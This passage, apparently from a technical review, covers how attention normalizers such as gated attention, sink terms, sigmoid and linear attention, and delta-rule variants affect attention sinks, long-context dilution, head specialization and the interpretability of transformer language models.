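|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Output, elementwise | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output, headwise | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On each value vector | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
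| Output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The extra parameters do not explain the improvement. The elementwise gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra query heads reduced the perplexity only to 5.953. The headwise gate adds just 1.6 million and gives almost the full improvement.

Qiu and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They narrowed the feed-forward layers in the gated versions to keep the parameter count equal. With 48 layers, one trillion training tokens and a peak learning rate of 0.0053, the plain model reached a perplexity of 7.363 and the gated model reached 7.101. When the peak learning rate was 0.008, the plain model diverged, while the gated model reached 7.078.

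Normalizing each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream also stabilizes such training. In a shorter run at the higher learning rate, it reduced the plain model's perplexity from 9.195 to 7.407, compared with 7.325 for the gate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that smaller activations help because they reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. In the longest runs, on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate removed most of the spikes in the loss but lowered the final perplexity only slightly, from 6.180 to 6.130.

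The largest gains came on long texts. Qiu and colleagues continued training the 3.5-trillion-token models on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which rescales the position information. At that length, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, compared with 31.7 for the plain model.

Before the extension, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, 79.8 and 79.5. Afterward, the gated model scored 72.9 at that length and the plain one 37.9. The gate mainly reduced the harm from changing the model's position information, so the later gap is not evidence that sinks had already been making the plain model worse at reading long texts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the plain model relied on sinks whose scores no longer worked after the change, but they acknowledge having no rigorous explanation.

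### Why does the gate help?

Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to nonlinearity. In plain attention, there is only a weighted sum between the value matrix and the output matrix, so the two act as one linear map, with rank at most 128, the number of coordinates in each head. A gate between the matrices makes the map nonlinear and therefore more expressive. A gate after the output matrix hardly helped (perplexity 6.017), which supports this explanation. Applying RMSNorm, which is also nonlinear, to each head's output without a gate reduced the perplexity to 5.847. This result is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues found that RMSNorm on each head also suppresses sinks.

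The other proposed reason is sparsity, meaning that most gates are close to zero most of the time. A gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 is still nonlinear, but it can't get close to zero. It achieved about half of the reduction in perplexity and left the sink almost unchanged. The gate shared by all heads achieved about 85 percent of the reduction, although the first token still received 30 percent of the attention weight. Much of the improvement in prediction therefore doesn't require sinks to disappear.

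To remove the sink, the gate also has to depend on the token that receives the information. A gate on a value vector belongs to the source token, so it can't be open for one receiver and closed for another. Wang found the same pattern in a model with 124 million parameters. With a learned gate on each value, the first token got 7.1 percent of the attention weight, compared with 6.0 percent in the plain model.

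Wang also suggests why papers disagree about what gates do. A gate on values can shrink a head's whole output, but it can also filter out individual irrelevant values. To separate these effects, Wang added value gates to models with a sink term, which already let them shrink a head's output. The filtering accounted for 16 percent of the combined improvement at 10 million parameters and 46 percent at 350 million. Qiu and colleagues' output gate can't filter individual values, because it acts after the head has added them up.

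Training dynamics help explain why the sink never forms. In Guo and colleagues' account, positions that attend to the first token push its value toward zero, which makes that token a better sink. An output gate multiplies both the output and the training signal that flows back to the values, so a gate of 0.05 makes this push 20 times weaker. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) confirms that active gates weaken the training signal to the first token's value.

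The effect may not appear in very small models. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models with about one million parameters and could not reproduce the reduction in sinks. Their result doesn't contradict the Qwen experiments, which used models more than a thousand times as large, but it suggests that studying gates only in toy models could be misleading.

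### Comparisons and later variants

The output gate depends only on the current token's vector, while the sink term's gate depends on how well the query matches the keys in view. This difference matters for the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. The head is in the first layer, where the current token's vector does not yet contain information about the previous token. An output gate there could not open specifically after an apostrophe, but a sink term's gate could, because a high score for the apostrophe would raise the log-sum-exp.

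The two repairs, a sink term and an output gate, perform about equally well. Fu, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, and at every size both repairs beat plain softmax by less than a point on an average of ten benchmarks. At 2 billion, the averages were 45.5 for softmax, 46.4 with a sink term and 46.3 with an output gate. The sink term did less well when Bae and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones. In their 3-billion-parameter models, both repairs raised the benchmark average from 60.8 to 61.6, but the sink term also raised perplexity on web text from 44.9 to 48.5.

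Bae and colleagues proposed a different rule, which rescales the softmax weights and then adds a small constant to each:

weight = α × softmax weight + (average α − α) / N

The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token, "average α" is a running average from training, and N is the length of the text. The 3-billion-parameter model with this rule scored 62.4, or 63.1 with an output gate added. But the rule makes the weights harder to read. At the last position of a text, the N constants add up to the average α minus α, so the total weight is always the average α. A low α there spreads the head's attention more evenly without reducing the total. When α is above average, tokens with almost no softmax weight get slightly negative weights.

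Fu, Song and colleagues apply a cutoff after softmax instead. When i tokens can be attended to, they add a learned offset divided by i to every weight and set negative results to zero. The offset starts at −1, so at first they subtract 1/i, the weight each token would have if all were equal. With that offset, the scores (2, 0, 0) give weights of 0.45, 0 and 0, and three equal scores give weights of zero.

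In their small test models, this reduced the average weight on the first token from 5.46 to 0.18 percent, while the loss rose from 2.62 to 2.64. When the offset started at zero, however, the first token still received an average weight of 4.15 percent, apparently because the model had already learned to use a sink early in training.

Exact zeros give a reader fewer tokens to examine, but the rule still gives the same output whether the tokens are all irrelevant or all equally relevant. At the initial offset, three scores of −5 and three scores of 100 both produce zeros.

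The simpler repairs are the ones that have spread to large models. According to Fu, Zeng and colleagues, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 use a sink term, while Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use an output gate. Rizwan and colleagues add Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot that uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated softmax attention in the other 24. Moonshot reported benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, so it is unclear whether the gate's effect on sinks carries over to that design.

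### What a reader gains and loses

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) lists reduced interpretability as a drawback of sinks, because they dominate attention maps. In layer 21 of the Qwen model, the first token had 83 percent of the attention weight without the gate and 4 percent with it. The gate therefore leaves far more weight for the other tokens, so the map can show more of the differences between them.

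One of Wang's measurements suggests that a sink term can make an attention map both more detailed and more faithful, although more detail doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Wang measured the share of weight that falls on the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors in each head, where the weights mislead most. This share was 46 percent in the plain model with 350 million parameters and 13 percent with a sink term. Since the sink term took 53 percent of the weight, these tokens received about 28 percent of what remained for real tokens, close to the 25 percent we would expect if weight and vector length were unrelated. Wang compared only one run of each model, and did so to study robustness to noise, not legibility.

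With a sink term, a reader can still see from the attention weights whether a head is on. If the weights on real tokens sum to 0.1, the gate is 0.1. A common implementation of gpt-oss returns only these weights, so the sink term's share is one minus their sum. The reader loses this information only if a visualization tool rescales the weights to sum to one.

With an output gate, the attention map no longer shows whether a head is active. A head with a gate of 0.01 can put a weight of 0.9 on a single token, and the map looks the same as if the gate were open. The training signal for these weights is also multiplied by 0.01, so training may have done little to shape the pattern. In a plain softmax model, a large weight on the first token suggests that the head is off, but interpreting any weight in a gated model requires checking the gate first.

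The gate is also an imperfect measure of how much a head adds to the residual stream. If training made a head's output matrix ten times larger and its gates ten times smaller, the head would compute the same thing. An average gate of 0.116 therefore doesn't show that the heads in the Qwen model are mostly off, and a head with a gate of 0.2 may add more than one with a gate of 0.8. Changes in one head's gate from token to token are easier to interpret than differences between heads. To compare heads, a researcher has to measure the length of the output after the gate.

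Elementwise gates create a further difficulty. Elhage and colleagues treat the value and output matrices as one fixed map that determines what a head moves. A headwise gate only scales the result of that map, but an elementwise gate changes the map for each receiving token. Suppose a head reads the value (1, 1) with a weight of 1 at two receiving positions. If the gates are (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second, the head passes on (1, 0) and then (0, 1), although the source and the weight are the same. In the Qwen experiments, the headwise gate achieved 88 percent of the elementwise gate's reduction in perplexity, so most of the benefit is available without this complication.

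No one seems to have compared circuits in matched language models with and without a gate or a spare term. The closest causal evidence comes from vision transformers. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with output gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but sinks that add a shared vector to many tokens rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The gated model therefore had many more sinks in total, all of a kind that anyone interpreting the model has to account for.

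This may not happen in language models, but measuring only the first token would not rule it out, since the new sinks could form on other tokens. Qiu and colleagues noticed that in the last layer of their model, the gate strengthened an existing tendency to focus on individual tokens. Fu, Zeng and colleagues warn that a gated model may still contain hidden sinks, so the explicit gate would show only part of a head's activity.

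The same researchers used the gates to estimate how active each head is, and found that a small, fixed group of heads dominates in softmax, sink-term and gated models alike. They then trained with a penalty that evens out the heads' average gates. This raised the average benchmark score at every model size they tested, by 1.4 points in the gated model with 2 billion parameters. It also made the pattern of active heads vary more between datasets. Heads that respond to particular kinds of text might be easier to label. But if the penalty also spreads each behavior over more heads, the circuits behind those behaviors could become larger.

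## Finding one relevant token: how the normalizer shapes heads

Adding a gate or a sink term to a language model changes both how it trains and how it weighs tokens, so the normalizer's own effect is hard to see. Single-location regression is a mathematical model simple enough to isolate that effect. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* to describe tasks in which a single token determines the answer and its position varies. In their example, a text has two sentences and only the sentiment of the second counts. Changing one word in that sentence can flip the answer, so a model has to find that word.

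### One head under different rules

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) compares attention rules on the task. Each token is a long vector of random numbers. One token, at a random position, is shifted by √ν along a hidden direction, so a larger ν makes it easier to find. The answer is that token's coordinate along a second hidden direction. A single head learns one direction for scoring tokens and another for reading their values, and it predicts the weighted sum of the values. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

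With unlimited data, the softmax head reaches the lowest error any method could. The probability that a token is the relevant one is proportional to e^(√ν × its coordinate along the first hidden direction). Dividing each exponential by the sum over all tokens gives the softmax weights, and the best prediction is the average of the values weighted by these probabilities. In this task, an attention weight is therefore the probability that the token holds the answer. The task favors softmax, because the exponential comes from the assumption of normally distributed noise.

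Linear attention, with a weight of 1 + score for each token, does worse. For sequences of L tokens, its lowest possible error is

error = 1 − (L + ν(L − 1)) / (L² + ν(L − 1))

With ten tokens, this error is 0.47 for ν = 10 and 0.09 for ν = 100. For large ν, it shrinks like 1/ν, while the softmax error shrinks exponentially. In a second version of the task, the relevant token is the one with the largest coordinate along the hidden direction. Softmax can make the error arbitrarily small by making its scores larger. The best linear error is 0.66 with ten tokens and 0.93 with a hundred, because the weight of the top token grows too slowly to outweigh all the others. The memory limits of linear attention don't cause these errors, since the head has access to every token.

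Part of softmax's advantage comes from the division rather than the exponential. Suppose ν is zero, so nothing marks the relevant token and the best strategy is to average all the values. If every sequence has two tokens, softmax and linear attention both have an error of 0.50. If lengths of one, two and three tokens are equally common, the softmax error falls to 0.39, but the linear error stays at 0.50 because linear weights can't adapt to the length.

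Duranthon and colleagues also tested an elementwise rule shaped like a sigmoid and a rule that divides each token's softplus, log(1 + e^s), by the sum over all tokens. Both had errors between those of linear and softmax attention. Varying the sequence length hurt the elementwise rule but not normalized softplus. Normalized softplus fell further behind softmax in longer sequences, because softplus grows only linearly for high scores, so the irrelevant tokens keep too much weight.

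A head does not necessarily learn everything its normalization rule lets it represent. If the rule turns opposite scores into opposite weights, as plain linear attention does, the training signal toward both hidden directions vanishes at a random starting point. Duranthon and colleagues therefore added the constant 1 to their linear rule. They then considered limited data, with the number of examples proportional to the number of coordinates per token. Softmax still had a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested, but it no longer matched the best possible method. The gap narrowed as the data grew. These predictions rely on the replica method, a statistical physics technique that lacks a full proof, but they closely matched the errors of heads the researchers trained.

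### When several heads look for the same token

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) extended the task to several heads. The relevant token can carry different signals, the other tokens contain only noise, and the model has to output the relevant token itself. The model averages the heads' outputs with equal weight, so no later step can remove the noise from a head that attends to the wrong tokens.

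They compared three rules. Ordinary softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials within each head. Softmax-1 adds a sink term with a learned size for each head, then multiplies every weight by a shared factor v to make up for heads that are nearly off. The third rule, B-softmax (short for Bayes-softmax), gives all the heads a common normalizer:

weight = e^(s + b) / (average over heads of Σ e^(s + b))

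Each head learns its own b. A head's weights can sum to anything between zero and the number of heads, but these sums always average one across the heads.

For example, suppose the signal can point in either of two opposite directions, and each of two heads detects one of them. There are five tokens, and the signal matches head 1. The relevant token has a score of 5 in head 1 and −5 in head 2, and the other tokens have scores of 0 in both. In the table, the error is the squared difference between the averaged weights and the ideal weights, which are 1 for the relevant token and 0 for the rest.

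| Rule | Head 1: relevant token | Head 2: each other token | Average on relevant token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Softmax-1 (b = 3, v = 2) | 1.72 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| B-softmax (b = 0) | 1.90 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

Head 2 finds no relevant token, but under ordinary softmax its weights must still sum to one, so about half of the output is noise. Sagitova and colleagues proved that if a signal and its opposite can both occur, this noise keeps the error above zero even for very strong signals. Giving each head a fixed learned weight doesn't solve the problem, because which head is useless varies by sequence. With softmax-1, the error can approach zero as the signal gets stronger. B-softmax can match the best possible method at any signal strength if it has one head for each possible signal.

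The disadvantage of ordinary softmax depends on whether heads need to be idle. When all the signals shared a direction that every head could follow, softmax and softmax-1 performed about equally well.

### Ten heads for handwritten digits

During training, all the heads first move together toward the average signal. They separate later, starting with the directions in which the signal varies most. With three such directions and eight heads, ordinary softmax heads settled on mixtures of all three, one for each of the eight combinations of plus and minus signs. B-softmax heads tended to align with single directions.

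Sagitova and colleagues found the same contrast with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each sequence had five patches of 784 pixels. One contained a faint digit under random noise, and the other four contained only noise. The model had ten heads, each with one learned number per pixel, so the pattern a head responds to can be displayed as an image. Every head showed several digits mixed together under ordinary softmax, while different heads showed clearly distinct digit patterns under B-softmax. Softmax-1 and B-softmax both had lower errors than ordinary softmax, although the paper reports these errors only in a graph.

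The normalizer plausibly explains this. An ordinary softmax head that recognized only sevens would add noise whenever the digit was a three, so each head does better by responding to many digits. Under B-softmax, the head that recognizes the digit dominates the shared denominator and suppresses the others, so a head can specialize without adding much noise. Competition between heads probably gives each one a simpler role. The ability to switch off doesn't seem to be enough to make heads specialize, since softmax-1 heads also learned mixtures in the synthetic task.

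Sagitova and colleagues could remove about four heads from a model with eight heads and four signal directions without much harm under any of the rules. Removing more heads did more harm under softmax-1 and B-softmax than under ordinary softmax, which suggests that both rules make the model depend on particular heads, even if softmax-1 heads are mixtures.

B-softmax makes heads easier to label but harder to study separately. In the example above, head 1 gives the relevant token a weight of 1.90. If head 2's scores for the other four tokens rose from 0 to 4, that weight would fall to 0.80, even though head 1's scores had not changed. Elhage and colleagues' decomposition of a layer into a sum of independent heads would no longer hold. Ablating a head would also become ambiguous, because deleting its scores from the shared denominator raises the weights in all the other heads.

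The digit result does not describe language models, where a softmax head can usually switch itself off by attending to a sink. The toy model has no sink token, and its sequences are very short. A head that spreads its weight evenly over n tokens of independent noise adds only 1/n of the noise variance of a single token, so idle heads do less harm in long texts. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also finds that softmax heads without a target add a nearly uniform background. Sagitova and colleagues note that value and output matrices could filter some of the noise too, and that redundant heads are almost harmless in a related model of in-context learning. No one seems to have trained a language model with B-softmax. The digit experiment is good evidence that a normalizer can determine whether heads specialize, but it does little to show that softmax is why heads in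 language models have several roles.

### The dilution bound

Long texts create a different problem for softmax, because every additional token adds to the denominator. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B. A token's weight is largest when its own score is B and every other score is −B:

weight ≤ e^B / (e^B + (n − 1)e^(−B)) = e^(2B) / (e^(2B) + n − 1)

With B = 2, no token can get more than about 5 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens, or about 0.05 percent among 100,000. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that this dilution eventually affects every softmax head that attends to the whole text. This happens because a model with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers can produce only a limited range of scores, however long the text.

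How soon the limit matters depends on the spread, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores (2B in the formula). Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. The table gives the highest possible weight for several spreads.

| Spread | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (B = 2) | 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
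| 5.7 (average head in Gemma 2B) | 23% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 14.8 (widest head in Gemma 2B) | over 99.9% | 96% | 72% |

An average head therefore can't single out one token in a long text, but the sharpest heads can. The widest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which imposes no practical limit at these lengths.

The bound also affects how to read attention weights. A weight of 0.05 may be the highest a head can produce in one text and unremarkable in a shorter one, so a fixed threshold for "high" attention doesn't work across lengths. A circuit that looks sharp on short prompts may stop working on long ones. Veličković and colleagues trained a single head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 percent with 16 items to 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384.

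### Length or competition?

The bound is only a maximum, and the actual weight depends on the other tokens' scores. If 32,000 tokens each score 15 points below the relevant one, together they get about 1 percent of the weight, whereas a single token that scores the same as the relevant one gets half.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this difference on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to recall the number. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96 percent of the questions correctly. When the filler was replaced with statements of the same form, some giving a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, attention to the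 right statement explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in the loss across the five models, compared with 2 to 8 percent for length. This is a correlation from one artificial task whose neutral filler was easy to tell apart from the answer.

Realistic text often contains more competitors. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid a one-line bug in a code repository and an error in a log of bank transactions. The accuracy of Qwen3 models dropped sharply as the researchers added surrounding code or transactions, which resemble the target far more than random words do. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering helped less and less as the text grew. Each reasoning token uses the same attention, so it can't recover a line that attention has barely reached.

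### Rescaling the scores

For the relevant token to keep a weight w against n − 1 equally strong competitors, its score must exceed theirs by

gap = log(n − 1) + log(w / (1 − w))

To receive a weight of 0.9, a token's score must lead the others by 9.1 points among 1,000 tokens and by 13.7 among 100,000. Since the required lead grows with log n, one remedy is to multiply all scores by s × log n, where s is a constant. With s = 0.43, the multiplier is about 3 for 1,000 tokens and 5 for 100,000. The weight of a token that leads by 3 points before scaling then rises from 0.88 to 0.97 between these lengths, but with a lead of 2 points it still falls, from 0.28 to 0.17. The scaling prevents this fall only if the original lead exceeds 1/s, or about 2.3.

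*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* tested this remedy on a small model that searches documents placed directly in its context. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the relevant document's share of one layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output vector's length shrank by only about a third, so the layer was passing on mostly irrelevant material. With 10,000 documents, the model found the right one for 0.5 percent of HotpotQA questions. A learned sink term raised this only to 1.0 percent, because it leaves the relevant document's share of each head's output unchanged. Scaling by log n raised it to 56.8 percent. Keeping only the 256 most promising documents for the later layers worked best, at 78.5 percent.

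The right amount of scaling depends on how the scores are distributed. With too little, the head averages over more and more tokens as the context grows. With too much, it puts all its weight on the top-scoring token, even if that is the wrong one. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a balance point of order log n in a geometric model and √(log n) when scores are normally distributed. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds that the balance point is a power of n in another model.

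Sharpening also can't correct a wrong ranking. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the sharpness of their trained head according to how spread out its weights were, which raised accuracy with 1,024 items only from 53.8 to 57.7 percent. Bansal and colleagues changed the scores themselves by briefly training the query matrices on the input text. This raised Qwen3-4B's average results on two sets of long-text tasks by 12.6 and 14.1 points.

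Another option is a normalizer that can assign some tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyzes entmax, a family of such normalizers. With one member, a token that scores at least 1 point higher than every other token gets all the weight, no matter how many tokens there are.

### What happens without a normalizer

In sigmoid attention with a fixed bias, extra tokens don't lower the relevant token's weight, but the small weights of irrelevant tokens add up. If the relevant token has a score of 4 and the others −4, the relevant token gets a weight of 0.98 and each of the others gets 0.018. The irrelevant weights total about 18 among 1,000 tokens and 1,800 among 100,000.

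How much damage this does depends on the values. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of n. For values of length 1, the sum's length would be about 0.6 among 1,000 tokens and 5.7 among 100,000. Marion and colleagues found the same square-root growth in their elementwise version of single-location regression. Their head's error approaches the best possible only if this accumulated noise vanishes, which requires the sequence to be short relative to the number of coordinates per token. If the values share a common direction, the sum grows in proportion to n.

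Avoiding this accumulation in the worst case again requires a gap that grows with log n. To put a weight of 0.9 on the relevant token and a total of 0.1 on all the others, a sigmoid head needs a gap of about 11.4 among 1,000 tokens and 16.0 among 100,000. The increase of 4.6 is the same as for softmax. The bias of −log n that Ramapuram and colleagues use limits the total weight on irrelevant tokens, but the relevant token then needs a score above log n to get a weight of more than one half.

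ReLU attention can avoid both problems, because tokens with negative scores get a weight of exactly zero. But dividing by the length n, as image models needed, brings dilution back, because the weight of a token with a fixed score then shrinks as 1/n. Veličković and colleagues add that rules without a normalizer make it harder to rank tokens meaningfully. A sigmoid head's attention map is similarly hard to interpret in a long text, because the many weights of 0.018 may together contribute most of the output, even though each looks negligible next to the weight of 0.98.

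## Linear attention and hybrids: what they can learn

In single-location regression, linear attention did worse than softmax even though the head could use every token. In a language model, linear attention is further limited because the layer compresses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size instead of storing each one. Any information from the text that is used later has to fit into that summary. In return, the computation required to produce the next token does not grow with the length of the text.

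### How the tokens collapse into one matrix

Without the exponential and the normalizer, a head's output for a query q is

output = Σ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j. Each term equals (vⱼkⱼᵀ)q, where vⱼkⱼᵀ is a matrix. Its entry in row a and column b is coordinate a of the value times coordinate b of the key. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

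output = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = Sq

The matrix S does not depend on the query. The model can therefore build it up one token at a time and discard the keys and values:

new S = old S + vkᵀ

Under softmax, the exponential prevents this step.

If keys and values have 128 coordinates each, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. An ordinary softmax head stores 256 numbers per token, so it matches that size after 64 tokens. After a million tokens, it holds 256 million numbers, while S is still the same size.

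To include Katharopoulos and colleagues' normalizer in this scheme, the model only has to keep a running sum of the transformed keys as well. More recent designs usually leave the normalizer out. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine newer rules, all without a denominator. Like the large sigmoid models, the newer designs tend to apply normalization elsewhere. For example, the linear layers of the hybrid model *Kimi Linear* scale every query and key to a standard length and apply RMSNorm to each head's output.

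### Interference between stored values

Suppose a head stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The memory is

S = 1 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 8)

A query of (1, 0) should retrieve 1, but it returns 7 because the second value is added with a weight of 0.6. Softmax compares the query with each key separately. If the head multiplies the scores by 10, they become 10 and 6, so softmax gives weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the output is about 1.16.

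Interference disappears when the keys are at right angles to each other, but a space with 128 coordinates has room for only 128 such keys. Two random keys of length 1 in that space have a typical dot product of about 1/√128. If n other values of similar size and random sign are stored, the interference is about √(n/128) times the size of one value. With 128 other tokens, the interference is about as large as the value being retrieved. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference the central failure that later variants try to fix.

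### Decay gates and the delta rule

The simplest fix is to let old entries fade. Before each new entry, the model multiplies S by a number between 0 and 1:

new S = γ × old S + vkᵀ

Lightning Attention uses a fixed decay factor γ for each head, while Mamba-2 computes γ from the input (*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, 2026). In both, a token's weight is its score multiplied by all the decay factors since it appeared. With a fixed γ of 0.99, a token keeps 37 percent of its original weight after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 1,000, however important it is.

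The delta rule, used in a design called DeltaNet, corrects the memory instead. The head first looks up what S already returns for the new key and then writes only the difference:

new S = old S + β (v − old S k) kᵀ

The learned factor β, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the difference to write. In the example, take β = 1. After the first entry, S = (1, 0), which returns 0.6 for the second key. The difference from 10 is 9.4, so

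S = (1, 0) + 9.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.64, 7.52)

A query with the second key now returns exactly 10, but one with the first key returns 6.64, only slightly better than 7. The delta rule makes the latest entry exact, but it doesn't protect earlier ones with similar keys. Its advantage is clearest when a text updates a fact. If the head stores 1 and then 10 under the same key, plain linear attention returns 11 and the delta rule returns 10.

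Gated DeltaNet combines the two ideas by shrinking the whole memory before applying the correction. The table compares the rules on the original example, with β = 1 and a decay factor of 0.5 for the rules that use decay.

| Rule | Query for the first value (1) | Query for the second value (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 7 | 10.6 |
| Decay only | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| Delta rule | 6.64 | 10 |
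| Decay and delta rule | 6.32 | 10 |
| Softmax, scores × 10 | 1.16 | 9.84 |

The 6.5 in the second row consists of 0.5 from the first value and 6 from the second. The decay reduces the first value's contribution along with the clutter, so 6.5 is not really a better answer than 7.

The delta rule also makes a token's weight depend on the keys of later tokens. In plain linear attention, each token's weight is its own score. Under the delta rule, the answer of 6.64 is 0.64 × 1 + 0.6 × 10. The first token's weight has fallen from 1 to 0.64 because a later token had a similar key. Tokens therefore compete for weight, as they do under softmax, but they do so when the head writes to memory, before later queries are available.

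### Kimi Delta Attention

Gated DeltaNet has to shrink the entire memory by the same factor, whereas Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate decay factor for each coordinate of the key. Decay factors of 0.9 and 0.1 would turn the memory (7, 8) into (6.3, 0.8), preserving most of what lies along the first coordinate and clearing most of the second. The delta rule then writes the new entry as before. A newer variant, Gated DeltaNet-2, also controls erasing and writing separately, instead of using the single factor β for both.

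Cerruti and colleagues compared these rules in models with 350 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens. KDA reached the lowest loss, while a model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers trained fastest. Replacing some of the linear layers with softmax layers generally lowered the loss but slowed training.

Even with its finer control, KDA cannot perform some operations. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that if β and all the decay factors lie strictly between 0 and 1, the matrix that KDA applies to its old memory has only real eigenvalues between 0 and 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. Repeating the same update therefore makes every component of the old memory fade, and none can flip its sign or oscillate. To track whether the number of identical tokens so far is even or odd by flipping a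 sign at each one, a head would need an eigenvalue of −1.

### Recall and copying

A fixed-size memory can store only a limited amount of information, whatever its update rule. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b states, so it can't distinguish more than 2^b texts. With 16-bit numbers, the 128 × 128 matrix above has 262,144 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so one such head could store at most about 15,800 random tokens, even with perfect encoding. More heads and layers add capacity, but any fixed model has a length beyond which it cannot copy every text. Ordinary text is easier to store than serial numbers or unfamiliar names because much of it is predictable.

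*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that transformers have an advantage over recurrent networks with a fixed-size state in repeating a long sequence, looking up the token at a given position, and associative recall, where the model has to return the value that appeared with a given key. Recurrent networks have the advantage in one result, which concerns brackets nested to a limited depth. A one-layer transformer has to grow with the length of the text to handle them, while a recurrent network of constant size is enough. Transformers with several layers can handle the brackets too, so this advantage hardly matters in practice.

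The update rule affects how much of its available capacity a trained model uses. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* compares models with two layers and two heads on three artificial tasks: writing a sequence backwards, recalling the values paired with several keys, and tracking the contents of 64 stacks. KDA was the most accurate on every task at all tested lengths, from 256 to 2,048 tokens, and it learned the first two tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which has decay but no delta rule, failed all three. Because the models are very small, this failure is better evidence of how easily models learn recall with that rule than of what a large Mamba-2 model could do.

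### Softmax as a stack of recurrent memories

Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, compare the two kinds of attention in a different way, by expanding the exponential:

e^s = 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …

The term s is linear attention. Each higher term can also be written as a recurrent memory, because the nth power of a dot product is a dot product between longer vectors, with dⁿ coordinates if the original keys have d. For 128-coordinate keys, the second-order memory has keys of 16,384 coordinates and the third-order memory about 2.1 million. Linear attention keeps only one of the infinitely many memories that add up to softmax attention before normalization.

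Approximating the exponential by 1 + s loses more when the scores are larger. For a score of 0.1, 1 + s is 1.10 and the exponential is 1.11. For a score of 4, they are 5 and 54.6. Dropping the higher terms could therefore work for a head that averages broadly, but not for one that has to pick out a single token. Mongaras and Larson argue that softmax is more accurate because of the higher terms, which capture combinations of coordinates.

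To test what the normalizer contributes, they then kept the exponential and replaced the denominator in Llama-style models with about 300 million parameters. One version divided the output vector by its own length, and another multiplied it by a learned gate. On three text datasets, the first version followed the loss of ordinary softmax almost exactly. The gated version was slightly worse and its loss sometimes spiked, even though they also divided by the text length, capped the scores and clipped the gradients.

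Mongaras and Larson conclude that the denominator mainly acts as a norm, which keeps the output at a stable size. For a single head, the softmax denominator multiplies all the weighted values by the same number, so it changes the length of the output but not its direction. Dividing by the output's own length instead also preserves the direction, so the experiment shows that the model doesn't need the particular length that softmax gives the output. Tokens still compete for influence on the direction, so the experiment doesn't show that this competition is unimportant. A head in the modified model also can't use a sink with a tiny value to shrink its output, yet the loss stayed the same. That fits the earlier finding that models can predict text well without ordinary sinks.

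### When softmax behaves like linear attention

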